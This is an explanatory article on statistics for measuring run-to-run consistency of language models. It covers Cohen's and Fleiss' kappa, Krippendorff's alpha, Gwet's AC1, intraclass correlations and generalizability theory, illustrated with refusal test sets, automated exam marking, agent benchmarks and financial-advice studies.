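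*Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended kappa to any number of raters, who need not be the same people for every subject. *Fleiss' kappa* uses the average pairwise agreement as P_o and calculates P_e from the pooled answers. In the example, the pooled shares are 40%, 15% and 45%, so P_e is 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.45² = 0.385, and kappa is (0.667 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.46.

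*Krippendorff's alpha*, which comes from content analysis, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of pairs that don't match, here 0.333. D_e is the probability that two answers drawn from the whole pool of twenty fall into different categories, here 0.647, so alpha is 0.49. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey of these coefficients, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, shows that this version of alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples, so the two converge as the number of items or runs grows. Alpha also works when some runs are missing, for instance after a timeout.

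The statistics described so far count every disagreement equally. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, gave each pair of categories its own weight, so that a full answer against a refusal can count for more than a full answer against a partial one. Weighted kappa is limited to two raters, but alpha can use such weights with any number of raters. Placing a partial answer halfway between a full answer and a refusal raises alpha in the example to 0.58. Someone has to choose the weights, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different choices give different values for the same data.

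*Gwet's AC1* keeps Cohen's formula but changes the chance term. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced it for cases where one category dominates. With q categories and pooled shares π_k,

P_e = Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1)

This is 0.31 in the example, which makes AC1 0.52. The same twenty responses have produced six values between 0.46 and 0.80, so a figure for "agreement" means little without the name of the statistic.

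### Runs are interchangeable raters

Cohen's kappa suits two specific raters, such as a strict doctor and a lenient one, whose habits persist from patient to patient. The labels "run 1" and "run 2" only record the order in which the answers arrived. Suppose two runs on ten yes/no items match on eight, four with yes and four with no. If run 1 has yes and run 2 has no on both remaining items, Cohen's kappa is 0.62. If each run has yes on one of them, it is 0.60. Swapping the run labels on one item changes Cohen's kappa even though the model is the same. Fleiss' kappa is 0.60 in both cases because it pools the answers from the two runs.

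Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients, such as Fleiss' kappa and alpha, for measuring the reliability of a procedure rather than of particular raters. They add that the difference from Cohen's version is usually small and shrinks as the number of raters grows, so a published Cohen's kappa between two runs is rarely far from the pooled value. If the provider updated the model between the runs, the order of the runs matters, and it is better to directly compare the category shares before and after the update.

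Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between people, because runs of one model share all their training and can all repeat the same error. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* argues that kappa can sometimes indicate validity, but cautions that the errors in the paired measurements may not be independent.

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label patterns of biased thinking in 2,530 texts, with five runs per setting, and calculated Fleiss' kappa for each label. The average kappa ranged from 0.78 for GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 to 0.52 for GPT-4o at 0.7. Two human annotators had earlier agreed on only 33.7% of a subset, but that figure is raw agreement between two different people, so it doesn't show that the model labels better. Experts who compared the model's labels with the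 human ones showed no clear preference.

Pooling also assumes that a category means the same thing on every item. This is true of "refused" but not of multiple-choice letters, because option D on one question is unrelated to option D on the next. Kappa calculated on the letters corrects for how often each letter occurs, which is of no interest. For such items, the evaluator can report percent agreement on the letters, which is clearer, or first score each answer as right or wrong.

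### Why kappa depends on the mix of items

A short derivation shows what kappa measures for a yes/no outcome such as refusal. Let p_i be the probability that the model refuses item i, and let p̄ be the mean of p_i over the items.

1. Two independent runs on item i agree if both refuse or both answer, which has probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)² = 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i).
2. Averaging over the items gives P_o = 1 − 2·mean[p_i(1 − p_i)].
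3. The pooled chance term is P_e = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄).
4. The mean of p_i(1 − p_i) equals p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p_i), where Var(p_i) is the variance of p_i across items.
5. Substituting these into Cohen's formula leaves

κ = Var(p_i) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

Kappa's numerator is the between-item variance, and its denominator is the total variance of a single yes/no answer to a randomly chosen item, so kappa is the share of that total that comes from differences between items. Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979), in *Large sample variance of kappa*, showed that kappa is nearly identical to a one-way intraclass correlation.

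Kappa can be low even when a model's answers are consistent. If a model refuses each prompt with probability 0.98, two runs agree 96% of the time, but kappa is zero because the refusal probability is the same for every prompt. If the model always refuses every prompt, kappa is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

Two imaginary test sets of 200 prompts show how large the effect can be. Set A resembles a collection of harmful requests, and Set B mixes harmful and harmless ones. Each contains ten prompts that the model refuses half the time.

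| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Always refused | 190 | 95 |
| Always answered | 0 | 95 |
| Refused half the time | 10 | 10 |
| Expected agreement between two runs | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| p̄ | 0.975 | 0.5 |
| Var(p_i) | 0.0119 | 0.2375 |
| p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.0244 | 0.25 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The model is equally consistent on both sets: each has 190 prompts on which its answer never varies and ten on which either answer is equally likely. Kappa is nearly twice as high for Set B because that set includes some prompts the model always answers one way and others it always answers the opposite way.

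Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, defined kappa in this form and interpreted it as the expected difference in refusal probability between two different prompts, one chosen by picking a run that refused and the other by picking a run that answered. In Set B, the expected p_i is 0.975 for a prompt chosen by a refusal and 0.025 for one chosen by an answer. In Set A the figures are 0.987 and 0.5, the latter because only prompts with a p_i of 0.5 ever produce an answer. A single run therefore separates the prompts well in Set B and poorly in Set A.

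### The dispute over prevalence

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this dependence on the mix, known as the *prevalence effect*, is a defect. Artstein and Poesio defend it. If 95% of items belong to one category, two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement is worse than chance. They argue that a reliable procedure must distinguish between the categories, and that when one is very common, the test is whether raters agree on the rare one. They show that kappa in such cases is close to the probability that a second rater uses the rare category, given that the first did. In Set A, if one run answers a prompt, another run answers it half the time, and kappa is 0.49. Anyone worried about harmful answers would want to know how often a second run also answers, which the 97.5% agreement does not show.

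A low kappa also means that a study needs more prompts. A researcher might use one run per prompt to test whether refusal is associated with some yes/no feature of the prompts. By Kraemer's approximation, this test needs about 1/κ times as many prompts as it would with perfectly reliable classifications, even if the feature is measured without error. For Set A, that is roughly twice as many.

Critics object that kappa depends on the mix of cases, which isn't a property of the rater. Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) addressed the resulting paradoxes in *High agreement but low kappa*. In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative and agree on 118 (94.4%), but the pooled kappa is −0.03. Gwet also shows that if raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases, changing the proportion of positives doesn't affect their percent agreement, but kappa approaches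 zero as that proportion nears 0% or 100%. By Kraemer's own figures, a diagnostic test that is right for 95% of ill people and 95% of healthy people has a kappa of 0.81 if half the population is ill, but only 0.45 if 5% is.

Supporters of chance correction can reply that, in the example of the 125 people, the raters never agreed that anyone was negative. Both raters called 118 people positive, and they disagreed about the other seven, who were the only cases that tested whether the raters could tell the categories apart.

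AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters know the answer to most cases and guess on the rest, so only matches involving a guess count as lucky. Both sets fit this assumption, and in each the coin-flip prompts produce lucky matches on five of the 200 prompts. Removing these matches gives the value AC1 is meant to estimate, (0.975 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025) = 0.974, for both sets. AC1 is almost exactly equal to this value for Set A and slightly below it for Set B.

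AC1 estimates the amount of guessing from the overall category shares, using 4p̄(1 − p̄). In Set B this equals 1, which implies that guessing affected every comparison, although only ten prompts involve any chance. Gwet defends the approximation mainly for very common or very rare categories. AC1 also assumes that an answer is either certain or a fair coin toss, which does not fit language models well because a model may, for example, refuse a prompt on 90% of runs.

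Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, raise a more basic objection to AC1's chance term. For two categories, this term is 2p̄(1 − p̄), the *disagreement* expected by chance. With percent agreement held fixed, AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes more common, while kappa falls. AC1 can also be nonzero when the raters' answers are unrelated. A model that refuses each prompt with probability 0.95, regardless of its content, usually gives the same answer on two runs, but its refusals carry no information about the prompts. Its kappa is zero and its AC1 is about 0.90.

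*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, found AC1 more stable than kappa in ratings of 67 patients for personality disorders. This result doesn't settle which coefficient is better, because researchers disagree about whether a coefficient should be stable when the mix of cases changes.

A simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each category, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommended in the medical journal BMJ in 2013. *Specific agreement* on refusal is the probability that a second run refuses, given that a first run on the same prompt did. Specific agreement in Set A is 98.7% for refusing and 50% for answering, and in Set B it is 97.5% for both. With two categories and pooled shares, kappa is the sum of the two specific agreements minus 1, which for Set A is 0.987 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.49. The two figures therefore provide all the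 information in kappa and also show which category is unstable. This seems the best way to resolve the dispute for run-to-run inconsistency, at least when there are only two or three categories.

### What "substantial agreement" is worth

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The scale labels values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified patients by their likelihood of having multiple sclerosis.

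The labels are misleading for the two test sets, because the model answers ten prompts inconsistently in each, yet its agreement is labelled "moderate" on Set A and "almost perfect" on Set B. Even with the "almost perfect" label, the answers to 5% of the prompts in Set B can be as random as coin flips. That may be trivial for a film recommender and unacceptable for requests about weapons.

The verbal labels for kappa can also mislead on real data. Perron and colleagues used them to describe agreement between their model and a human reviewer. Kappa for hallucinogens was 0.63, or "substantial", yet the reviewer rejected 44% of the records the model had flagged. For inhalants, kappa was 0.42, or "moderate", and the reviewer rejected 65%. Perron and colleagues sensibly disregarded the labels and excluded both categories from substantive use.

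Other fields use different thresholds. Content analysts have traditionally required 0.8 and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, a range that Landis and Koch call "substantial". Krippendorff, who proposed those cut-offs, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". *Benchmarking Kappa* developed a separate benchmark for software process assessments because it wasn't obvious that the medical and social-science scales applied. According to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. A scale that omits the item mix and the consequences of a mistake can't settle whether to deploy a model. Vach and Gerke add that the Landis and Koch labels should not be applied to AC1 at all, since it behaves so differently from kappa.

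### Confidence intervals from resampling items

An agreement statistic from a few hundred prompts needs a confidence interval. A test of whether kappa exceeds zero is much less useful, because some agreement beyond chance is nearly certain. Formulas for the standard error exist, but some published versions were wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) corrected the early ones in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, and Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979) corrected the formulas used when the set of raters changes.

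Resampling, or bootstrapping, avoids the formulas and works for every statistic in this section:

1. From the N items in the test, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn item together.
3. Recalculate the statistic on the new set, including the pooled category shares.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

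The unit of resampling has to be the item because runs on the same item resemble each other, so 200 prompts with ten runs each are not 2,000 independent observations. Resampling single answers would also break up the pairs of same-item answers that are compared to measure agreement.

With human raters, resampling subjects isn't enough if the conclusions are to extend to other raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual estimators ignore the variation from the choice of raters. For example, a strict doctor is strict with every patient, so resampling patients doesn't capture the differences between doctors. Runs in separate sessions have no such consistent tendency across items, so resampling items also captures run-to-run noise, and the interval covers both sources of variation. This fails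 if something links the runs across items, for example if the evaluator collected every first run on a quiet night and every second run at a busy hour.

Suppose an evaluator runs Set A twice. The model refuses 192 prompts both times, answers three both times, and refuses once and answers once on five. Agreement is 97.5%, with a bootstrap interval of 95.0 to 99.5%. Kappa is 0.53, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.85. The kappa interval is so wide because kappa here depends on only eight prompts. About 5% of the resamples contain none of the three prompts that the model answered both times, and in those resamples kappa drops just below zero. More runs on the same prompts would greatly reduce the uncertainty, most of which concerns how the model responds to the few prompts on which its behavior varies. The bootstrap is only approximate with so few informative prompts, so an evaluator should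 publish the counts next to the interval.

### Choosing a statistic

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| How often do two runs on the same item match? | Percent agreement |
| How dominant is the usual answer to one item? | Modal share, with the number of runs |
| If one run gives a particular answer, how often does another? | Specific agreement for that category |
| How well does one run distinguish between the items in this set? | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
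| The same, when some disagreements are worse than others? | Krippendorff's alpha with stated weights |
| How much agreement remains if raters either know or guess, and one category dominates? | AC1, next to percent agreement |

Cohen's two-rater kappa is not included because there is no reason to prefer it for repeated runs. Comparing two models by kappa requires using the same items, and even then the models may differ in p̄, which affects kappa. On a set of harmful requests, a model that refuses nearly all of them can have a lower kappa than one that refuses half, even if both models' runs agree equally often.

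## Intraclass correlation and variance components for scored answers

When an answer is a number, such as an exam mark or the share of savings to hold in stocks, the size of a disagreement matters as well as its frequency. Marks of 7 and 8 for the same essay are much closer than marks of 2 and 9, but percent agreement counts both pairs as mismatches. The standard alternative splits each score into three parts:

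Y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Y_ij is the score of run j on item i, and μ is the mean over all items and runs. The item effect a_i is the distance of the item's true mean from μ, and the run effect e_ij is the distance of this run from the item's true mean. The item effects have variance σ_b² (the between-item variance) and the run effects have variance σ_w² (the within-item variance). The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

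ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation also equals the correlation between two runs across the items. For answers scored 0 or 1, kappa estimates this same quantity, so the intraclass correlation depends on the mix of items just as kappa does.

Suppose a model marks four student answers out of ten, three times each.

| Student answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
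| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

With n items and k runs on each, an analysis of variance estimates the two variances as follows:

1. Average the variances within the items. The result is the within-item mean square, WMS, which estimates σ_w². Here it is 0.5.
2. Take the variance of the item means, here 6.67, and multiply it by k. The result is the between-item mean square, BMS, here 20.
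3. Each item mean still contains some run noise, so the variance of the means exceeds σ_b² by σ_w²/k on average. Subtracting this excess gives σ_b² = (BMS − WMS)/k, here 6.5.
4. Divide σ_b² by the sum of the two variances, which gives 6.5/7 = 0.93.

In terms of the mean squares, the estimate is

ICC(1,1) = (BMS − WMS) / [BMS + (k − 1)WMS]

The subtraction in step 3 can produce a negative value when the items hardly differ. Researchers usually report such an estimate as zero.

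### Six forms of the ICC

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms for studies in which several judges rate the same targets. The first number in the brackets describes the design:

- ICC(1,·) assumes that a different set of judges rates each item, so any difference in strictness counts as error.
- ICC(2,·) assumes that the same judges rate every item and that they are a sample from a larger population. Differences in strictness still count as error, but the analysis estimates them separately.
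- ICC(3,·) assumes that these judges are the only ones of interest and ignores differences in their average strictness.

The last two forms need a mean square for judges (JMS), which is n times the variance of the judges' average scores, and a residual mean square (EMS), which covers the variation that neither items nor judges explain:

ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / [BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n]

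ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / [BMS + (k − 1)EMS]

The choice of ICC form can greatly change the result with human judges. In an example from Shrout and Fleiss, four judges rate six targets, and the same 24 ratings give an ICC(1,1) of 0.17, an ICC(2,1) of 0.29 and an ICC(3,1) of 0.71. The values differ because the judges ranked the targets similarly but differed widely in how high they scored.

Runs of one model are interchangeable, so the three forms of the ICC should give nearly the same value, and ICC(1,1) matches the design best. A clear gap between ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) would suggest that something shifted the scores of whole runs, such as the provider updating the model halfway through. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 geometry exams four times. Each run's mean mark was between 15.09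 and 15.18 out of 40, so the form of the ICC makes almost no difference for these data.

The second number in the brackets is 1 if the ICC describes a single score and k if it describes the average of k scores. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability ρ of one run into the reliability of an average of m runs:

ρ_m = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the marking example, reliability rises from 0.93 for one run to 0.975 for the average of three. Solving the formula for m gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability. For example, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 takes six runs per item.

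Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 short science answers three times each. Their abstract reports ICC(3,k), the reliability of the average of the three runs, as 0.977 for GPT, 0.992 for DeepSeek and 0.981 for Qianwen. The single-run values in the paper are 0.935, 0.977 and 0.945, and applying the Spearman-Brown formula to them gives the values in the abstract. The single-run values are the relevant ones for a school that scores each answer once.

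The distinction matters more when single runs are unreliable. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models repeatedly infer callers' emotions and other states from call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 metrics met their reliability criteria. They found that some metrics were too unstable to guide a live system's response to one caller but became stable after aggregation, and so could be used to analyse many conversations later.

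### Keeping the original units

An ICC has no units, so it cannot tell a student how many marks might change if the model marked the exam again. The *within-item standard deviation*, s_w = √WMS, can. In the example it is 0.71 marks. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives the *repeatability coefficient*:

RC = 1.96 × √2 × s_w

The √2 appears because the difference between two runs includes the noise from both. If the noise is roughly normal and similar across items, two runs on the same item will differ by less than RC about 95% of the time. In the example, RC is 1.96 marks.

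Unlike the ICC, neither quantity depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the same model marks a class whose students are similar in ability, so the between-item variance is 0.5 instead of 6.5. The ICC drops from 0.93 to 0.50, although the model is just as consistent and RC is still about 2 marks.

Scores with a nearly perfect ICC can still vary enough between runs to change who passes. In Schaus and Ronval's results, ICC(2,1) was 0.991. The differences between runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 marks, so RC is about 2.2 marks out of 40. Of the 435 exams, 23 (5.3%) passed on some runs and failed on others, given a pass mark of 20. Those exams averaged 19.88 marks, so the noise changed the result only in borderline cases.

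The noise was also uneven across exams. The two marks were identical in 67.5% of pairs of runs, and 213 exams received the same mark all four times. Schaus and Ronval report a mean within-exam standard deviation of 0.52, while the standard deviation of the differences implies an s_w of 1.14/√2 = 0.81. These figures can both be right because s_w averages the variances before taking the square root, which gives more weight to exams with large swings. Evaluators who report the repeatability coefficient should calculate it from s_w and also publish the distribution of differences, since a single coefficient describes neither the stable half of the exams nor the most erratic ones.

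The ICC can be high even when runs rarely give exactly the same score. In Zhao and Li's study, GPT had a single-run ICC of 0.935, but its scores for the same answer matched exactly only 36.1% of the time. The average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. Exact matches were rare because each score was the average of five ratings and could take many slightly different values. The ICC was still high because the differences between runs were small compared with the differences between the student answers, which ranged from correct to completely off-topic.

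Whether such differences matter depends on how the scores will be used. A difference of 0.24 points hardly matters for ranking answers. But Zhao and Li also classified answers as correct if they scored at least 3.0, and GPT's average score for officially correct answers was 3.18. That is only 0.18 points above the threshold, less than the average difference between two runs.

The ICC and exact repeatability can also rank models differently. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 291 marking criteria from handwritten exams, with five runs each. Pixtral had a higher ICC(2,1) than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 versus 0.790) but lower exact repeatability (36.4% versus 41.9%). Pixtral's marks changed more often but by smaller amounts relative to the spread between answers.

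### Sixty-four runs per question on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed the ICC as a standard measure for AI agents, models that use tools and work through several steps. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search on all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, an agent benchmark with three difficulty levels. They also tested eight model configurations on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. They ran each model 64 times per question and used another model, o4-mini, to judge each answer right or wrong.

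ICC(1,1) ranged from 0.304 (GPT-4o, Level 3) to 0.774 (GPT-5, Level 1) on the full GAIA set, and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. The within-item variance here includes more than token sampling, because search results could change between runs, the judge could err, and any run that exceeded 120 seconds counted as wrong.

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the ICC needs 8 to 16 runs per question to stabilize on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning, but their own figures call this into question. They base the conclusion on estimates that fall as the number of runs increases. For GPT-4o on Level 1, the ICC was 0.648 with two runs and 0.561 with 64.

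Their formula for the between-item variance is the variance of the question means. It omits the subtraction in step 3 above, so its estimate is too high by σ_w²/k on average, and the error is largest when there are few runs. To calculate how much of the fall this explains, we use the 64-run results for GPT-4o on Level 1. These give a between-item variance of 0.100 and an ICC of 0.561, which imply a within-item variance of 0.078. We assume these values are right apart from the small correction still due at 64 runs. The table compares the reported ICC with the ICC that the omission alone would produce, and with the reported ICC after correction.

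| Runs per question | Reported ICC | Predicted from the omission alone | Reported ICC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.565 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.558 |

The omission explains nearly nine-tenths of the fall. With the correction, two runs would have given almost the same estimate as 64. The same calculation for GPT-5 predicts its two-run ICC to within 0.001 on all three levels. It is less accurate for GPT-4o on Level 3, predicting 0.48 against a reported 0.428. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of those attempts correctly, so a two-run estimate depends on very few successes. Correcting the reported values there gives 0.20 with two runs, 0.27 with four and 0.30 with 64, so a few more runs do help when successes are rare.

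Mustahsan and colleagues recognise that few runs lead to an overestimate of the between-question variance, but they treat it as a reason to collect more runs. The subtraction removes most of the problem at no cost. What remains is mainly uncertainty from the small number of questions, which extra runs cannot remove. They recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for the ICC. For normally distributed scores, however many runs there are, the standard error cannot fall below about

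ICC × (1 − ICC) × √(2/(n − 1))

With the 26 questions of Level 3 and an ICC of 0.63, this floor is 0.066. Lowering it to 0.03 would take about 120 questions. Right-or-wrong scores are not normally distributed, so these figures are approximate, but they show why it makes sense to add questions before adding dozens of runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues' other doubtful conclusion is that GPT-5 was dramatically more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3, where its ICC was 0.629 compared with 0.304. The within-item variance can be calculated from the between-item variance and ICC in their table. Doubling the within-item variance gives the probability that, of two runs on the same question, one is right and the other wrong.

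| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Between-item variance | Within-item variance | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.054 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.064 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.094 | 19% |

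GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 1, about equally consistent on Level 2 and much less consistent on Level 3. Its ICC still rose on Level 3 because the between-item variance increased more than eightfold. GPT-4o failed nearly every Level 3 question, so its scores hardly differed between questions and had little room to vary between runs. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably, some only sometimes and some never.

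GPT-5 is still the better choice for someone who needs a correct answer, since it was right nearly seven times as often as GPT-4o. The ICC is also valid. For a given accuracy, the total variance of a right-or-wrong score is fixed, and the ICC is the share that comes from differences between questions. That share was higher for GPT-5, so its correct answers fell more consistently on the same questions. But someone who asks the same Level 3 question twice is twice as likely to get one right answer and one wrong answer from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o.

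When two models have the same accuracy on the same questions, the total variance is the same for both, so a higher ICC means less variation between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate their case with two agents that are both 73% accurate but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs would differ on about 13% of questions for the first agent and 28% for the second. When accuracy differs, as it usually does when a new model replaces an old one, a higher ICC may not mean less variation between runs.

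They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, but a gain in accuracy can itself lower the ICC. On FRAMES, GPT-4o with search was 64% accurate with an ICC of 0.735, while GPT-5 with search was 77% accurate with an ICC of 0.496. The within-item variance rose from 0.063 to 0.089, which alone would have lowered the ICC to about 0.66. The rest of the drop came from the between-item variance, which halved as GPT-5 got more of the questions right. Like kappa, the ICC is undefined for a model that answers every question correctly on every run. Judging whether a gain in accuracy could be luck still requires the standard error of that gain.

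### Synthetic survey respondents

Some researchers ask language models to fill in questionnaires as if they were particular people. Each item is then a description of a person plus the questionnaire, and the ICC measures how well repeated runs distinguish one imagined person from another.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. To test reliability, they repeated a panel of 30 profiles 20 times with each model. ICC(1,1) ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About three-quarters of the models scored at least 0.78, the figure the researchers took from published retests of people.

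This comparison favours the models. People's attitudes to work may change between the test and the retest, whereas the model receives the same profile each time. The ICCs also describe composite scores, which average the answers to several questions and so are less noisy than single answers.

The models did not answer like people, even where they were more repeatable. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for the humans, because the models avoided the ends of the scale. For every model, a simple classifier could tell the synthetic respondents from the real ones almost perfectly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that synthetic answers cannot replace a human sample.

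Reliability also varies with the question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs for each of 340 simulated respondents on two questions. GPT-5.4-mini had an ICC(2,1) of 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had values of at least 0.97 on both. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories differed from the ICC by less than 0.01 in every case, so the choice between them makes little difference for repeated runs on a rating scale.

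### Financial advice

For financial advice, the original units are easier to interpret than an ICC. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models what percentage of a household's financial assets should be in stocks. They sent each model the same prompt twice for each of 200 real household profiles. The average difference between the two recommendations ranged from 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4.2 for Mistral Large 4. If the noise were normally distributed, the repeatability coefficient would be about 2.5 times the average difference, or between 1.5 and 10 points. Models tend to recommend round numbers, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

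The study mainly examined inconsistency in people's survey answers, which often change when a survey asks them twice about their willingness to take risks. Replacing a household's first answer with its second, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, moved the recommended stock share by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. For these models, the client's inconsistency therefore affected the advice far more than the model's did.

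In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a model wrote advice in prose, and a further step translated the prose into numbers. Repeating the whole process gave a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for the share in stocks. Repeating only the translation of a fixed piece of advice gave 1.6 points. Because variances add, the translation accounts for roughly 1.6²/6.5², or 6%, of the variance, so nearly all the inconsistency came from writing new advice. Bakshi and colleagues asked for a single number, which may be one reason their figures are lower, but the two studies also used different models and client profiles.

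### Adding judges and occasions

The one-way model puts everything except the item into one error term. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides that term into its sources, called facets. Suppose a model answers each item in n_r fresh runs, and each of n_j judges scores every answer. The error variance of an item's average score, for the purpose of ranking items, is

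σ²_run/n_r + σ²_item×judge/n_j + σ²_residual/(n_r n_j)

The middle term is the variance from judges disagreeing about which items deserve higher scores, and more runs don't reduce it. If the absolute score matters, as with a pass mark, the error also includes σ²_judge/n_j, which comes from some judges being stricter than others. The *generalizability coefficient* is the between-item variance divided by the sum of that variance and the ranking error. With one judge and no judge variance, it reduces to an ICC. Estimating the variance components is called a *G-study*, and using them to compare possible designs is called a *D-study*.

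*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which three models score 120 written requests by learners of English. Each model scores the requests five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. The item is the request, and the facets are the instruction wording, the scoring model and the run. The estimated variances were 1.089 for true differences between requests, 0.278 for disagreements between wordings and models about which requests were better, and 0.108 for run-to-run variation and other unexplained error.

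If one model with one wording scores every text, its preferences recur on each run and look like real differences between texts. The agreement between its runs is therefore (1.089 + 0.278)/(1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.93. When the preferences count as error, the coefficient for one run is only 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. Kishore compares several ways to spend more on scoring:

| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per text | Generalizability coefficient |
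|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

With one wording and one model, the coefficient cannot exceed 1.089/1.367, or 0.80, no matter how many runs are added. These numbers come from a simulation and illustrate the arithmetic, not the behavior of real models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern in its applications, where the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance and further repeats mattered much less.

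The occasion is also a facet, since all the runs in one session may share a temporary influence. With human participants, the occasion can matter much more than the model. *Explain Your Code* (2026) studied an AI system that examines students orally on their programs. When the grading model scored the same 50 transcripts five times, its scores were consistent, with an ICC of 0.978 and a within-item standard deviation of 1.7 points. But a student's oral score in one sitting was a poor predictor of their score in another, with a correlation of only 0.313 across 212 pairs of sittings.

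The analysis must also specify which differences the scores are meant to detect. An ICC over items treats differences between items as the signal. A benchmark usually exists to compare AI systems, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the system the object of measurement. The troublesome error is then a judge's preference for particular systems. If a judge favours one system's style on every question, only adding judges, not questions, can average out the bias.

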